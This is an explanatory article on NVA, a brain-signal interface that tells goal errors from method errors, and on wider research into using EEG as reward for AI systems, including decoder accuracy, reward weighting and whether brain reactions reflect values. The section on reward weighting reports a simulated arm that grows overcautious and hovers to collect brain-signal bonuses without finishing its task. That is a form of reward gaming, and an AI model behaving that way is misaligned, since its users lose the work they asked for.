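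### Asking the brain twice

One remedy is to act only after two detections. If the two were independent, the decoder would detect an error twice with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and give two false alarms on a good step with probability $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Over 1,000 steps, that would produce 32 real double alarms and 38 false ones. About 46% of the double alarms would be real, but the robot would miss 36% of its errors, up from 20%.

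Two readings from the same person are never quite independent. If a phone rings as the robot turns towards the fridge, a second reading of the same EEG will include the same reaction to the phone. Readings from two successive steps share less, but a loose electrode, tiredness or a misunderstanding of what the robot is doing can affect both. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the fridge is empty will object to every step towards it.

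A correlation $\rho$ between the two readings changes the probability that both report an error, from $p^2$ to

$$P(\text{both}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability for one reading. With $\rho = 0.5$, the chance of a double false alarm triples to 0.12 and the chance of a double hit rises to 0.72. That makes 36 real alarms and 114 false ones, so only 24% are real. Most of the benefit of the second reading has gone. A second wrong step in a row also tends to provoke a weaker reaction.

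Designers also have to decide which of the decoder's answers needs confirming. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) describes a robot arm that learned the meaning of hand gestures from its user's error reactions. Its decoder judged two overlapping windows of EEG around the same event, and the robot received positive feedback only if both windows indicated a correct action. This makes approval more trustworthy but causes more false alarms, because an error detected in either window is enough to withhold approval. That suits a robot that is still learning and wrong fairly often, but a robot that is nearly always right needs the opposite rule, in which both windows must indicate an error before the action is treated as wrong.

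### Confusing the goal with the method

NVA can also detect a real error but label it incorrectly. If it mistakes a method error for a goal error, the AI drops a correct goal. In the opposite case, the AI keeps the wrong goal and refines its method of reaching it. KAIST tested the algorithm with missing feedback but gave no figures for either kind of mislabeling.

Suppose a thirsty person expected water from the tap, and the robot brings it from the fridge. If the decoder wrongly reports a goal error, the robot may take the bottle to a guest instead. The person then sees the water they wanted being taken away, which should produce a large negative RPE and give the decoder a good chance to correct the mistake. But if the algorithm has already ruled out the original goal, it will try every other goal before returning to that one.

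Mistaking a wrong goal for a wrong method does less damage at first, but may be harder to correct. Say the person wants water and the robot brings coffee from the machine. The decoder wrongly reports a method error, so the robot fetches coffee from a flask. By now the person has little hope of water. If they gave water a probability of 0.2 and coffee from a flask a probability of 0.05, the second coffee produces an RPE of only −0.2 and an SPE of 0.95. The RPE, which signals a wrong goal, has shrunk, while the new method has kept the SPE large. The decoder is therefore more likely to report another method error, and the robot may try a third way of getting coffee.

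The reliability of a label also depends on how common each kind of error is. For example, a robot might make nine method errors for every goal error, with a decoder that labels each kind correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 errors, the decoder would correctly label 8 of the 10 goal errors but mislabel 18 of the 90 method errors as goal errors. So only 31% of its goal-error labels would be right, compared with 97% of its method-error labels. If the robot trusted both labels equally, most of the goals it abandoned would be correct ones.

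It would do better to weigh the two costs. If $g$ is the probability that the goal is wrong, the robot should drop the goal when

$$g > \frac{C_{\text{drop}}}{C_{\text{drop}} + C_{\text{keep}}}$$

where $C_{\text{drop}}$ is the cost of dropping a correct goal and $C_{\text{keep}}$ is the cost of keeping a wrong one. If these are five wasted moves and two, the threshold is 71%, and a label that is right 31% of the time isn't enough. If the robot is about to throw away papers that the person may need, $C_{\text{keep}}$ might be 20, which lowers the threshold to 20%. The same label should then stop it. No single setting of the decoder is right for both situations, so the AI needs the decoder's probabilities as well as its labels.

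### When a passing reaction becomes a command

Some mistakes would remain even if the decoder recognised every reaction perfectly, because people don't always want the system to act on their reactions. Interface designers call this the Midas touch problem. In a brain–computer interface, the system mistakes a passing perception or judgement for an intentional command. NVA is open to this problem because people can be surprised by something they approve of. Someone who sees the robot take a clever short cut may produce a large SPE, and NVA's rule would have the robot abandon the short cut.

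*When Noticing Is Not a Command* (Nguyen and Mayer, 2026) discusses the problem for cleaning robots that could help people with motor or speech impairments. A person who notices a spill may not want it cleaned up right away, because they might be resting or have guests. Nguyen and Mayer propose that the robot negotiate before it acts. One classifier estimates from the EEG whether the person has noticed something that may need cleaning. If that probability passes a threshold, the robot gives a small cue, such as a soft chime or a light. A second classifier then labels the person's reaction to the cue as confirmation, veto or uncertainty. The robot cleans only if the confirmation is clear, and otherwise does nothing.

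This is still a proposal. In the planned study, a hidden experimenter would operate the robot while participants wear EEG headsets and see the same dirt in different circumstances, for example with and without guests. Afterwards, participants would say whether they had wanted the robot to act. Nguyen and Mayer accept that EEG may not distinguish noticing from agreeing well enough, and that their cautious default could delay help the person would have welcomed.

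A version for NVA might have the robot turn towards the guest and pause before taking the water over. The decoder could then read a reaction to the proposed change, which is more useful than rereading the reaction to the old plan. But "do nothing" is a less obvious default for a robot in the middle of a task. If the robot carries on, it may keep doing what the person dislikes, and if it stops at every doubtful alarm, the 20-step route will take a long time. Carrying on is probably the better default when the next step is easy to undo.

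### Knowing when to ignore the EEG

A robot usually has other evidence, such as camera images or a record of its actions, so it can also decline to use the brain signal. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, published in November 2026, tests VECTA, a method that makes this choice case by case, on three existing datasets. In the first, 16 people judged whether a robot had selected the wrong target. In the second, 12 people watched a robot act correctly or incorrectly. In the third, 11 people planned a task with a robot, and the system had to predict which of them would act next.

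The researchers measured performance mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For an error decoder, this is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct action. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Predictor (AUROC) | Wrong target | Robot action | Next to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system, no EEG | 71.8% | 49.3% | 85.9% |
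| EEG only | 77.4% | 75.8% | 61.4% |
| Both combined | 83.0% | 76.9% | 86.7% |
| Combined, with shuffled EEG | 67.0% | 50.2% | 84.4% |

For the last row, the researchers paired each case with the EEG from a different case. This performed worse than the correctly matched combination in all three datasets, so the improvement did depend on the reaction to the particular event. EEG helped most where the existing system was weak. For the robot's actions, that system did no better than chance. For predicting who would act next, it was already good, and adding EEG made no significant difference.

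The averages conceal a lot of harm. Adding EEG failed to improve the prediction, and usually made it worse, in about 31% of cases in the first dataset, 29% in the second and 44% in the third. VECTA tries to spot these cases in advance. It looks at what the existing system, the EEG-only decoder and the combination each predict, how confident they are and how far they disagree, along with a rough measure of signal quality. From this, a small neural network estimates the gain from using EEG:

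$$\hat G = q\,m^+ - (1-q)\,m^-$$

Here $q$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how likely EEG is to help, $m^+$ is the expected improvement if it does, and $m^-$ is the expected damage if it doesn't. With $q = 0.6$, $m^+ = 0.05$ and $m^- = 0.10$, the estimate is −0.01. VECTA would ignore the EEG even though it would probably help, because $m^-$ is twice $m^+$.

When the researchers let VECTA use EEG in only 40% of cases, it kept 69% of the full benefit in the first dataset and 87% in the second. In the third, it did better than using EEG every time, though the gain was still tiny. EEG still made the prediction worse in 24%, 14% and 16% of the cases VECTA picked in the three datasets, respectively.

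The researchers also tried VECTA on three other datasets, without a fixed quota. One was EgoBrain, a set of EEG and first-person video whose creators include Wang, Han and Li of the NVA team. VECTA used EEG in 53% of EgoBrain's 137 segments, which significantly improved the predicted probabilities but not the accuracy. When the task was to recognise that a person was about to hand something over, VECTA used EEG in only 2% of cases, presumably because the hand's movement already showed the intention.

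For NVA, this suggests using the decoder mainly where behaviour is ambiguous, as with the cup. But the study doesn't show how well the decoder would work when errors are rare. The robots in its two error datasets were wrong 46% and 35% of the time. AUROC doesn't change with the error rate, so when errors are rare, a decoder with a good score can still give mostly false alarms. The researchers worked from stored recordings, and VECTA chose only after the EEG prediction was ready, so the user would have to wear the EEG cap even when the robot didn't use the prediction.

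### Li's case for an adaptive partner

Dongsheng Li told Mi-jeong Kim that current BCIs can't decode intentions with 100% accuracy, so the team pairs the BCI with a learning model that adapts to the person.

Such a pairing can plausibly work because combining repeated reports reduces the effect of the decoder's mistakes. Suppose a decoder is right 73.5% of the time and an agent tries the same action in the same situation five times. If the mistakes are independent, the majority of the five reports will be right 88% of the time. False alarms also do little harm to an agent that learns this way, even though most alarms are false, because they are spread over many good actions, each of which still gets more approval than disapproval. The 17% figure is a problem mainly for an AI that makes a drastic change after a single alarm.

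Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues review experiments in which machines still learned when the decoder made mistakes. Iturrate and colleagues had 12 people watch a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one, using a decoder that was right about 73.5% of the time. The devices started with random movements and learned from the viewers' error reactions. They reached about 12 targets per run, compared with about 2 for random movement. By the end, the cursor needed 1.2 times the ideal number of moves, and the arms needed about twice the ideal. In simulations by Schiatti and colleagues, an agent found the person's target in 3 to 5 steps with a perfect decoder, 7 with one that was 80% accurate and 15 with one that was 60% accurate.

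Other results in the review are less favourable. Luo and colleagues used a decoder that was 70% accurate to train agents in four harder simulated environments, and the agents learned poorly. Akinola and colleagues tested seven people but reported learning results for only the five whose reactions they could decode well enough. An adaptive partner evidently needs a minimum amount of reliable information, and that amount seems to rise as the task gets harder.

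Li gave no figures for the KAIST collaboration, and KAIST's simulations can't fill that gap unless we know how accurate the simulated decoder was. The successful experiments also differ from NVA's intended use because their agents could repeat the same choice many times while the goal stayed the same. A person who wants a glass of water won't wait through repeated deliveries so that the robot can average the decoder's readings. Repetition also doesn't help when the decoder makes the same mistake every time. If it always reads one user's amusement as a goal error, repeated readings will train an AI that adapts to them more and more strongly to avoid whatever amuses that user.

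## What brain feedback has achieved in other AI systems

Most AI systems that learn from brain activity use a single quantity, usually the probability that the person has noticed an error or is satisfied with a result. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes feedback in general as information about how good or bad an agent's behaviour is. *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots* notes that research on robots has mostly extracted simple reward and error signals from the brain. NVA is new in dividing the error into two kinds. Some older systems are ahead of it in other ways, because people used them live or the researchers published detailed results.

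### Error reactions as rewards

Researchers began using ErrPs as rewards for machines around 2010. The early tasks had very few states and only two actions, and the ErrP was the agent's only reward. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Duo Xu of Georgia Tech (not Xin Xu of the NVA team), Agarwal and colleagues pointed out another weakness. Earlier researchers had trained the decoder on the task the agent was supposed to learn. To label the training examples, they had to know which actions were right, and anyone who knows that can simply program the agent.

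Xu and Agarwal's team trained a brain-signal decoder on one game and tested it on another. Five people watched an agent that made one move every 1.5 seconds in three simple games. In Catch, the agent moved a cart to catch a falling egg. In Maze, it had to reach a target on a 10-by-10 grid, and in Wobble it moved a cursor along a line. The decoder's AUROC on Maze was 89% when it was trained on Maze, 81% when trained on Catch, and 69% when trained on Wobble. If NVA's two signals transfer equally well, a user could calibrate the decoder with a game instead of having the robot make deliberate mistakes in the kitchen.

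The team also reduced the amount of watching. In the simplest version, the agent lost points whenever the decoder detected an error during training. This took reactions to about 2,070 moves on average, or 52 minutes of watching. In the improved version, each person watched 20 complete games before training began, which came to about 506 moves or 13 minutes. The software used the decoded reactions to estimate a reward for every action in every state, including those the person hadn't seen. During training, it added this estimate $r_{\text{human}}$ to the game's own reward:

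$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta(n)\,r_{\text{human}}, \qquad \beta(n) = 3e^{-n/80}$$

Here $n$ is the number of games the agent has played. The weight $\beta$ starts at 3 and falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. Human guidance thus counts most at the start, when the agent rarely reaches the target by itself. The decoder's mistakes do little damage later because the weight is small by then. Human feedback made training 2.25 times as fast overall.

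This approach suits a maze whose target stays the same. If the person changed their mind after the recording, the stored reward would keep sending the agent to the old target. NVA is meant to handle such changes, so it can't collect all the reactions it needs in advance.

Xu and colleagues also tested button presses as an alternative to EEG. They asked online workers to press one key for a correct move in a maze and another for a wrong one. With 1.5 seconds per move, workers recognised 74% of the correct moves but only 53% of the wrong ones. With half a second, the figures fell to 56% and 22%. The EEG decoder correctly classified 70% of the correct moves and 73% of the wrong ones, so it seemed better at catching mistakes. However, the button pressers were anonymous workers at home, while the EEG came from volunteers in a laboratory. Even at the slowest speed, the researchers excluded a quarter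 of the workers for responding to fewer than half of the moves. A household robot that brings one drink at a time would also give its user plenty of time to press a button.

### What the weighting changes

Two studies led by Suzie Kim, at Korea University, applied the idea to robot arms. They call it reinforcement learning from implicit human feedback. Their decoder, a small neural network called EEGNet, estimates the probability $p$ that the person saw an error. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, which uses a simulated arm with seven joints, the total reward at each step is

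$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary reward for the task and $\alpha$ is the weight of the brain signal. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a step with $p = 0.2$ earns a bonus of 0.09, and a step with $p = 0.9$ costs 0.12.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Suzie Kim, 2025) used $1-p$ instead. The two formulas differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the best behaviour if every attempt lasts equally long. But if an attempt ends when the robot succeeds, $1-p$ gives the robot a little reward for every step it delays.

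In that thesis, a simulated arm had to pick up a can and put it on a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. One version of the agent got a reward only for finishing, with penalties for collisions. A second also got a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path. A third got the finishing reward and the brain signal. In the last third of training, the first version succeeded 0% of the time, the second 54% and the third 39%. The brain signal therefore replaced much of the hand-designed reward, although the arm's routes with the brain signal were no more direct than those of the agent that never succeeded.

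The agent in the seven-joint study trained for 250,000 steps instead of 150,000 and succeeded 22% of the time even without EEG. The researchers then tried five weights for the brain signal.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No EEG | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

At 0.5, the arm hit fewer things but also finished the task less often than without EEG. The researchers attributed this to excessive caution, which the formula can produce. Suppose success is worth 10 and an attempt lasts 1,000 steps. An arm that hovers harmlessly, with $p$ averaging 0.4, would collect $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 1000 = 50$ from the brain signal if later rewards counted in full. That is more than the reward for success, so the arm would have little incentive to go near the can. Bonuses from potential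 shaping would cancel over a whole route, but these don't, so they can change which behaviour earns the most.

The other rows are less clear. The researchers concluded that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but at 0.1 and 0.2 the table lists more collisions than without EEG. Individual results also varied widely at every weight. In the thesis, the best weight was 0.7, the highest that Suzie Kim tried. Knowing a good weight for one task and formula evidently helps little in choosing one for another, and the owner of a household robot couldn't run thousands of attempts to find the right one.

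A more basic problem is that nobody watched either arm. The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes, and the software replayed it while the simulated arm trained. To provide useful feedback, the software would have to classify a move as a mistake and then select a recording of a person reacting to one. The feedback would then depend on the programmer's definition of a mistake, and the EEG would only add realistic noise. If the software instead played the recordings in order regardless of what the arm did, the reward would contain no information about its moves. Neither publication makes clear how the software matched recordings to moves. Retraining the arm with shuffled recordings would help show whether the reward depended on what the arm did.

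Repeating the training with a live person would also be hard. The thesis used two seconds of EEG for each reaction, so a separate reaction to each of 150,000 steps would take 83 hours.

### Predicting the reaction from the scene

One way to avoid those 83 hours is to train a network to predict the brain response and use its predictions as feedback. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated car in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*. They recruited 32 people and analysed data from 20, excluding the rest for motion sickness or poor engagement with the task.

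Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They followed a car that braked at unpredictable moments, and the researchers told them that another car was close behind. The researchers measured the P3, the slower brain response that follows surprising events. It was stronger when participants had to brake than when software worked the pedals and they only steered. This is a drawback for using the P3 in self-driving cars, because a passenger is in much the same position as the participants when they only steered.

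The researchers then trained a small network to predict from images of the road whether the response would be strong or weak. Its predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As the driving agent learned in simulation, it lost up to one point per step for scenes the network rated likely to produce a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and received a reward for keeping a sensible distance. Nobody had to wear electrodes during this training or afterwards.

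The agents drove in a different simulated town from the one they had trained in. The driving score, out of 100, combines the distance covered with penalties for collisions.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Human rankings of video clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

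For the middle row, three people compared 2,000 pairs of clips, which took about 10 hours. Each score is based on five training runs. If the ranges are standard deviations across those runs, the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning in emergency braking is unlikely to be due to chance. The 13-point lead over human rankings could easily be due to chance, and so could both differences in the left turn.

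It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from the brain signals. In this task, a strong P3 usually meant that the car ahead had just braked. The network may have learned to detect a braking car at close range, and a programmer could have written a penalty for that situation without recording anyone's brain activity. Comparing the network with one trained on shuffled brain responses would show how much the EEG contributed.

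NVA couldn't use this method to resolve goal–action ambiguity, because a network whose only input is the scene must give the same output whenever the scene is the same. If a robot brings water to someone who has picked up a cup, the network would predict the same reaction whether that person was thirsty or wanted the cup for a guest. It could learn what most people dislike, such as a near collision, but not what a particular person wants at that moment. Zhuang and colleagues also acknowledge that their network works only for the kind of situation it was trained on.

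### Images and text

Brain feedback is attractive for generative AI because people often know that a picture is wrong before they can explain why. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps revising a picture until the viewer's EEG indicates satisfaction. To train the decoder, they showed 10 people 130 pictures each, with the prompts that produced them. Participants rated every picture twice as satisfactory or not, and the researchers dropped pictures with inconsistent ratings. The best decoder, which was trained on a large body of earlier EEG recordings and then adapted to this task, was right 81% of the time.

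If the decoder detects dissatisfaction, a second AI model compares the picture with the original prompt, rewrites the prompt and requests a new picture. This can happen up to five times. The brain signal only determines whether to try again, so the second model must work out what was wrong. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of pictures that satisfied viewers rose from 65% to 92%. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older and weaker generator, it rose from 3% to 28%.

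These figures compare the first picture with the last, so they mix the effect of the brain signal with the effect of having more attempts. Suppose a generator satisfies the viewer 65% of the time, each new picture has the same independent chance, and the decoder is right 80% of the time. With up to five new pictures, the final success rate would be 88% even if the rewritten prompts were no better than the original, which is close to the 92% for GPT-4o. The same calculation gives about 10% for Stable Diffusion XL, so the rewriting probably helped there. Testing a version where the viewer presses a button to ask for another picture would show how much was lost by using EEG.

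Another difficulty is that the system relied on a button press to select which EEG to use. The decoder used the two seconds that ended 0.3 seconds before the participant pressed a button to give a rating. The researchers chose this window to exclude brain activity that prepares the hand to move. But they designed the system for people with severe speech or movement impairments, who may be unable to press a button. For them, the system would have to find the right two seconds in some other way.

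In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) tried to use EEG to train language models, with a method they call Cognitive Preference Optimization. They took existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews, and trained a decoder to pick the more positive of two sentences. With the text alone, the decoder was right 79.3% of the time. Adding the readers' EEG raised this by 3.6 points to 82.9%, whereas adding random noise lowered it to 75.4%.

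They then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a fairly small language model from 2019, to write positive reviews. It did about as well as models trained on explicit human ratings or on choices made from the text alone. With more training, its output became positive about almost everything. For example, it wrote "Absolutely!" after the opening of a hostile review that asked whether "we really need a 77-minute film".

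This was a useful test of the method, but it always treated the sentence that an existing dataset labeled more positive as the preferred one. A reader who hated the film and enjoyed a cruel review of it would count as preferring the praise. The decoder learned something about how people read positive and negative words, which isn't necessarily what they like.

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) comes closer to ordinary preferences. Its researchers recorded EEG from 21 participants as they compared pairs of answers from models that handle both images and text. The recordings contained some information about which answer people preferred, and matched human preferences better than AI-generated labels did. The researchers then combined the EEG with existing reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people will prefer. This worked better with real EEG than with noise, but not better than the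 reward models alone.

*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025) reports the most discouraging result for value alignment. The study used questionnaires to select people with egalitarian views and analysed brain recordings from 13 of them. Participants watched news clips about subjects such as racism and women's rights, then read comments one word at a time. The last word determined whether the comment agreed with their views. In a separate task, they read true and false statements, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy."

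A decoder could separate the morally charged last words from neutral words with 78% accuracy, and false statements from true ones with 66%. It could not distinguish moral agreement from disagreement. With the full recordings, it beat chance for only one of the 13 participants. The 78% may partly reflect the decoder detecting the end of a sentence, because the neutral words came from earlier in the comments, while the charged words followed a short pause and stayed on the screen longer.

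### How the systems compare

NVA appears in the last row of the table, with the results that KAIST reported.

| System | Signal | How the AI got it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Error | Recorded before training | No EEG | 2.25 times as fast |
| Suzie Kim | Error | Replayed recordings | Task reward only | 39% success, up from 0% |
| *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* | Error | Replayed recordings | Task reward only | 37% success, up from 22%, at the best weight |
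| Zhuang and colleagues | Surprise or effort | Predicted from the scene | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Score of 79, up from 16, in emergency braking |
| Zhang and colleagues | Satisfaction | Live | First picture | 92% satisfactory, up from 65%, with GPT-4o |
| Harada and Oseki | Positive or negative text | Existing recordings | Text only | Decoder accuracy of 82.9%, up from 79.3% |
| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | Preference | Offline | Existing reward models | No gain |
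| *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* | Moral words, factual errors | Offline, no AI trained | Chance | 78% and 66% accuracy |
| NVA | Wrong goal, wrong method | Simulation | One signal, or behaviour only | Faster, no figures |

Brain feedback helps most when the AI has little other feedback to learn from. A robot arm that gets a reward only at the end of a long task learns almost nothing at first, so even noisy brain feedback at every step helps a great deal. A reward model that has already learned from many human choices has much less to gain. The study of selective EEG use found the same pattern.

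NVA was also held to a tougher comparison than most of the other systems. It was compared with single-signal versions, which tests whether distinguishing goal from method is worthwhile. Beating an AI with no brain signal shows only that the signal contains something useful. But the other researchers mostly published the size of their gains, and Zhang and colleagues had people use their system live. Until NVA has both published gains and live results, its advance over the single-signal systems is mainly in the design.

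### The uses KAIST proposes

KAIST suggests using NVA in home and factory robots, cars, rehabilitation and education. Researchers have tried brain feedback in some of these areas, nearly always with one signal and in a laboratory.

Brain feedback has its best record with robots. In an experiment by Iturrate and colleagues, a real robot arm learned from the error reactions of people watching it. But none of the robots in these studies worked in a home, where the user would also be walking around and talking.

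For factories, the closest precedent may be supervision by a worker who steps in when the robot errs. Suzie Kim cites a 2020 study in which DelPreto and colleagues combined brain signals to detect errors with muscle signals to detect gestures, in real time. NVA's distinction might matter less in a factory than at home. A factory robot usually has a fixed goal, so most useful feedback would concern its method.

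The evidence for cars comes from simulators and games. Zhuang and colleagues improved a simulated car's braking, but they measured surprise or effort in people who were driving, not whether a passenger objected to the destination or how the car was getting there. NVA would also be too slow for emergencies, because the reaction comes only after the car has done something wrong. A car on a motorway travels about 15 metres in the half second before the decoder starts. Brain feedback could more plausibly teach a car how closely its owner likes to follow other traffic.

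Rehabilitation has the longest history with brain–computer interfaces. Poole and Lee write that the field has concentrated on medical uses, including helping patients recover movement and letting people with paralysis control wheelchairs. Suzie Kim cites a 2021 study by Batzianoulis and colleagues, who combined ErrPs with inverse reinforcement learning to customise an assistive robot arm. The case for EEG is strongest here, because some patients can't speak or use a button. But researchers often test such systems first on people who aren't patients. All 10 people whose recordings trained the picture decoder were healthy, with an average age of 21.5, and a decoder that works for them may not work for a patient with a damaged nervous system.

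Education is the least developed of the five. None of the systems above was used to teach, and the nearest evidence is the decoder that detected reactions to false statements with 66% accuracy. An AI tutor might use NVA to learn whether it had chosen the wrong topic or only explained it badly. But a student who believes whales are fish may show an error reaction when the tutor correctly says they are mammals. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* avoided this problem by discarding trials in which a participant misjudged a statement or was unsure, about 6% of the total. A tutor couldn't discard those moments, because they are when the student has something to learn.

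## What an involuntary reaction says about a person's values

An AI could decode a student's reaction perfectly and still be wrong to act on it, because the student may be mistaken. Whether error reactions should guide an AI depends on how closely they reflect the person's values and whether the person agreed to share them.

### The case for using the reaction

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, makes perhaps the most ambitious case for brain data, though he works for a neurotechnology company and so has an interest in the answer. Donoso observes that all voluntary actions originate in brain activity. Visible behaviour is therefore only part of what the brain is doing, and a brain recording could contain information that no amount of watching would provide. AI companies currently teach their models about human preferences mainly through ratings. Donoso argues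 that ratings capture only part of how people value things, and that recordings could add signals of expected reward, confidence, effort and self-control. Some of these signals arise automatically, so they are immediate and require no effort from the person.

In KAIST's release, Sang Wan Lee made a narrower argument for NVA, saying that AI could now go beyond visible behaviour and directly use signals that the brain generates while a person works with it.

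Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, uses smoking to show what behaviour can't reveal. One theory is that smokers weigh the future consistently and choose to smoke anyway. Another is that cues such as the sight of a cigarette trigger lapses that smokers regret. Both theories can predict the same purchases, the same response to expected price changes and the same stated wish to quit. But they imply different prediction errors, so a good enough brain measurement could tell them apart. Zhu thinks this is possible in principle but that the existing evidence isn't good enough. The same problem arises with the person with the cup, whose action fits two goals equally well.

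EEG can provide only some of the data Donoso hopes for. Several regions on Donoso's list, including the ventral striatum and the amygdala, lie deep in the brain, and Donoso suggests recording them with fMRI. Donoso also wants brain data to complement ratings and text.

A forum post, *Neuroscience and Alignment*, goes further and proposes decoding human values, or whatever generates them, directly from the brain. Because the brain is the only working example of a system with human values, the post argues, studying it could turn a philosophical problem into a scientific one. One commenter replied that moral reasoning is shaped by the brain that does it and might change in a much larger mind. Another doubted that anyone could find values in a brain without first deciding what counts as a value. NVA avoids most of this dispute because it looks for two reactions that its designers defined in advance,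 though they still had to decide what those reactions mean.

### Reactions and considered wishes

Suppose a robot pours a guest the last of a good wine that the host had hoped to keep. The host smiles and says nothing, but their brain may produce a clear negative RPE, which would give NVA grounds to infer that the robot had the wrong goal. Yet the host would be mortified if the robot took the glass back, because they wanted the wine but, on reflection, wanted even more to be generous.

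In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin lists several ways in which people value things. They choose them, and they have attitudes towards them, such as desires and beliefs about what is good. Their brains also unconsciously assign values to actions and outcomes, and people seem to be born disposed to find some things rewarding, such as food, and others punishing, such as injury. Butlin argues that an AI can't "learn what people value" until someone decides which of these it should learn. An RPE reflects the values that the brain assigns automatically, which can conflict with an attitude such as the host's generosity.

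Butlin also proposes that a set of values is a good target for an AI only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for the person living it. Avoiding negative RPEs fails this test badly, because someone who expected nothing or was in a dreamless sleep would score highly just by never being disappointed.

What people find innately rewarding is a better guide to their values. Butlin notes that a life rich in such rewards would include food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might also include knowledge and skill, since some researchers think that making progress in learning is itself rewarding. But direct brain stimulation might be just as rewarding. And if the brain's several learning systems use different rewards, a person has no single reward function for an AI to learn. NVA grew out of research on this division between learning systems, though that research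 doesn't require the systems to have different rewards.

Cravings make the conflict sharper. Zhu describes a model in which the value that drives a person's behaviour is a mixture of long-term and short-term interests:

$$U = \lambda u^L + (1-\lambda)u^S$$

Here $u^L$ is the long-term value, $u^S$ is the short-term value and $\lambda$ is the weight on the long term. For a smoker who is trying to quit, a cigarette might have a long-term value of −1 and a short-term value of 1. In the morning, $\lambda$ is 0.8, so the cigarette is worth −0.6, and the smoker tells the robot to keep the packet out of reach. In the evening, a craving lowers $\lambda$ to 0.2, so the cigarette is worth 0.6. If the smoker thinks there is an even chance that the robot will bring a cigarette, and it brings tea, which is worth 0, the RPE is −0.3. NVA would register a goal error even though the robot is doing what the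 smoker asked in the morning.

Designers can't tell from the brain signal which of the two wishes should count. Zhu argues that the answer depends on what makes someone's life go better, and that no measurement can establish this. A designer could reasonably give the morning's instruction priority over the evening's reaction, but would have to defend that choice with reasons that don't come from measurement.

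Low expectations cause a less visible problem. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a review of the debate, Julia Li (2026) repeats the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. Someone who has had years of careless home help may expect to wait an hour for a glass of water. A robot that takes an hour would then cause no negative reward prediction error (RPE). A rating might miss the problem too, but a carer could discover it by asking what the person would ideally like.

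### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Researchers disagree about whether even carefully stated preferences are a good guide to values. Most alignment methods, including those that train a model on people's choices between two answers, assume that preferences represent human values adequately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises this assumption. In Julia Li's summary, the paper proposes that an AI system follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on, rather than try to satisfy preferences in general.

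Philosophers distinguish "thin" judgements, such as "bad", from "thick" ones, such as "cruel" or "wasteful", which also describe what is bad about something. Julia Li argues that an AI needs this extra content to know why someone objects. This argument applies strongly to NVA because an RPE is about as thin as a judgement can be. If a robot throws out yesterday's soup, one person may object because they wanted to eat it and another because they hate waste. Either reaction could lead the robot to keep the soup next time, but only the person who hates waste would also want it to stop leaving the tap running while it fetches a glass.

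But the criticism also applies to behaviour, the source of information NVA is meant to improve on. People's actions often differ from their stated preferences because they lack options or are trading one value against another. Julia Li cites experiments in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. A brain signal can be worth adding even if it is an imperfect guide to values.

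The objection also matters less for a tool with a narrow job. A robot that fetches drinks for one person mostly has to pick the right drink and get it from the right place, and that person's preferences are usually enough for that. The objection matters more for KAIST's proposed tutor or car, which would have to account for a student's long-term interests or the safety of other people on the road.

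### From an error to a reward

A designer might try to use a series of reward prediction errors to work out what a person finds rewarding. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that knowing the exact form of the brain's reward function would help AI safety, but that it will be hard to find because primary rewards come from many drives that interact in complicated ways, and people also learn abstract rewards, such as a mentor's aesthetic values. The definition of a person's reward is also disputed. Slides by de Font Reaulx discuss the proposal that it consists of whatever the person wants for its own sake, such as their children flourishing. But people acquire such goals by learning, and learning seems to require a reward already.

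The formula for the RPE adds a difficulty of its own. Rearranged, it gives

$$r = \text{RPE} - \gamma V(s') + V(s)$$

A decoder that measured every RPE perfectly would still not reveal $V$, the value the person expected in each situation. Different guesses at $V$ give different rewards that all fit the measurements. These rewards differ by potential shaping, which is also one of the ambiguities in inferring rewards from behaviour.

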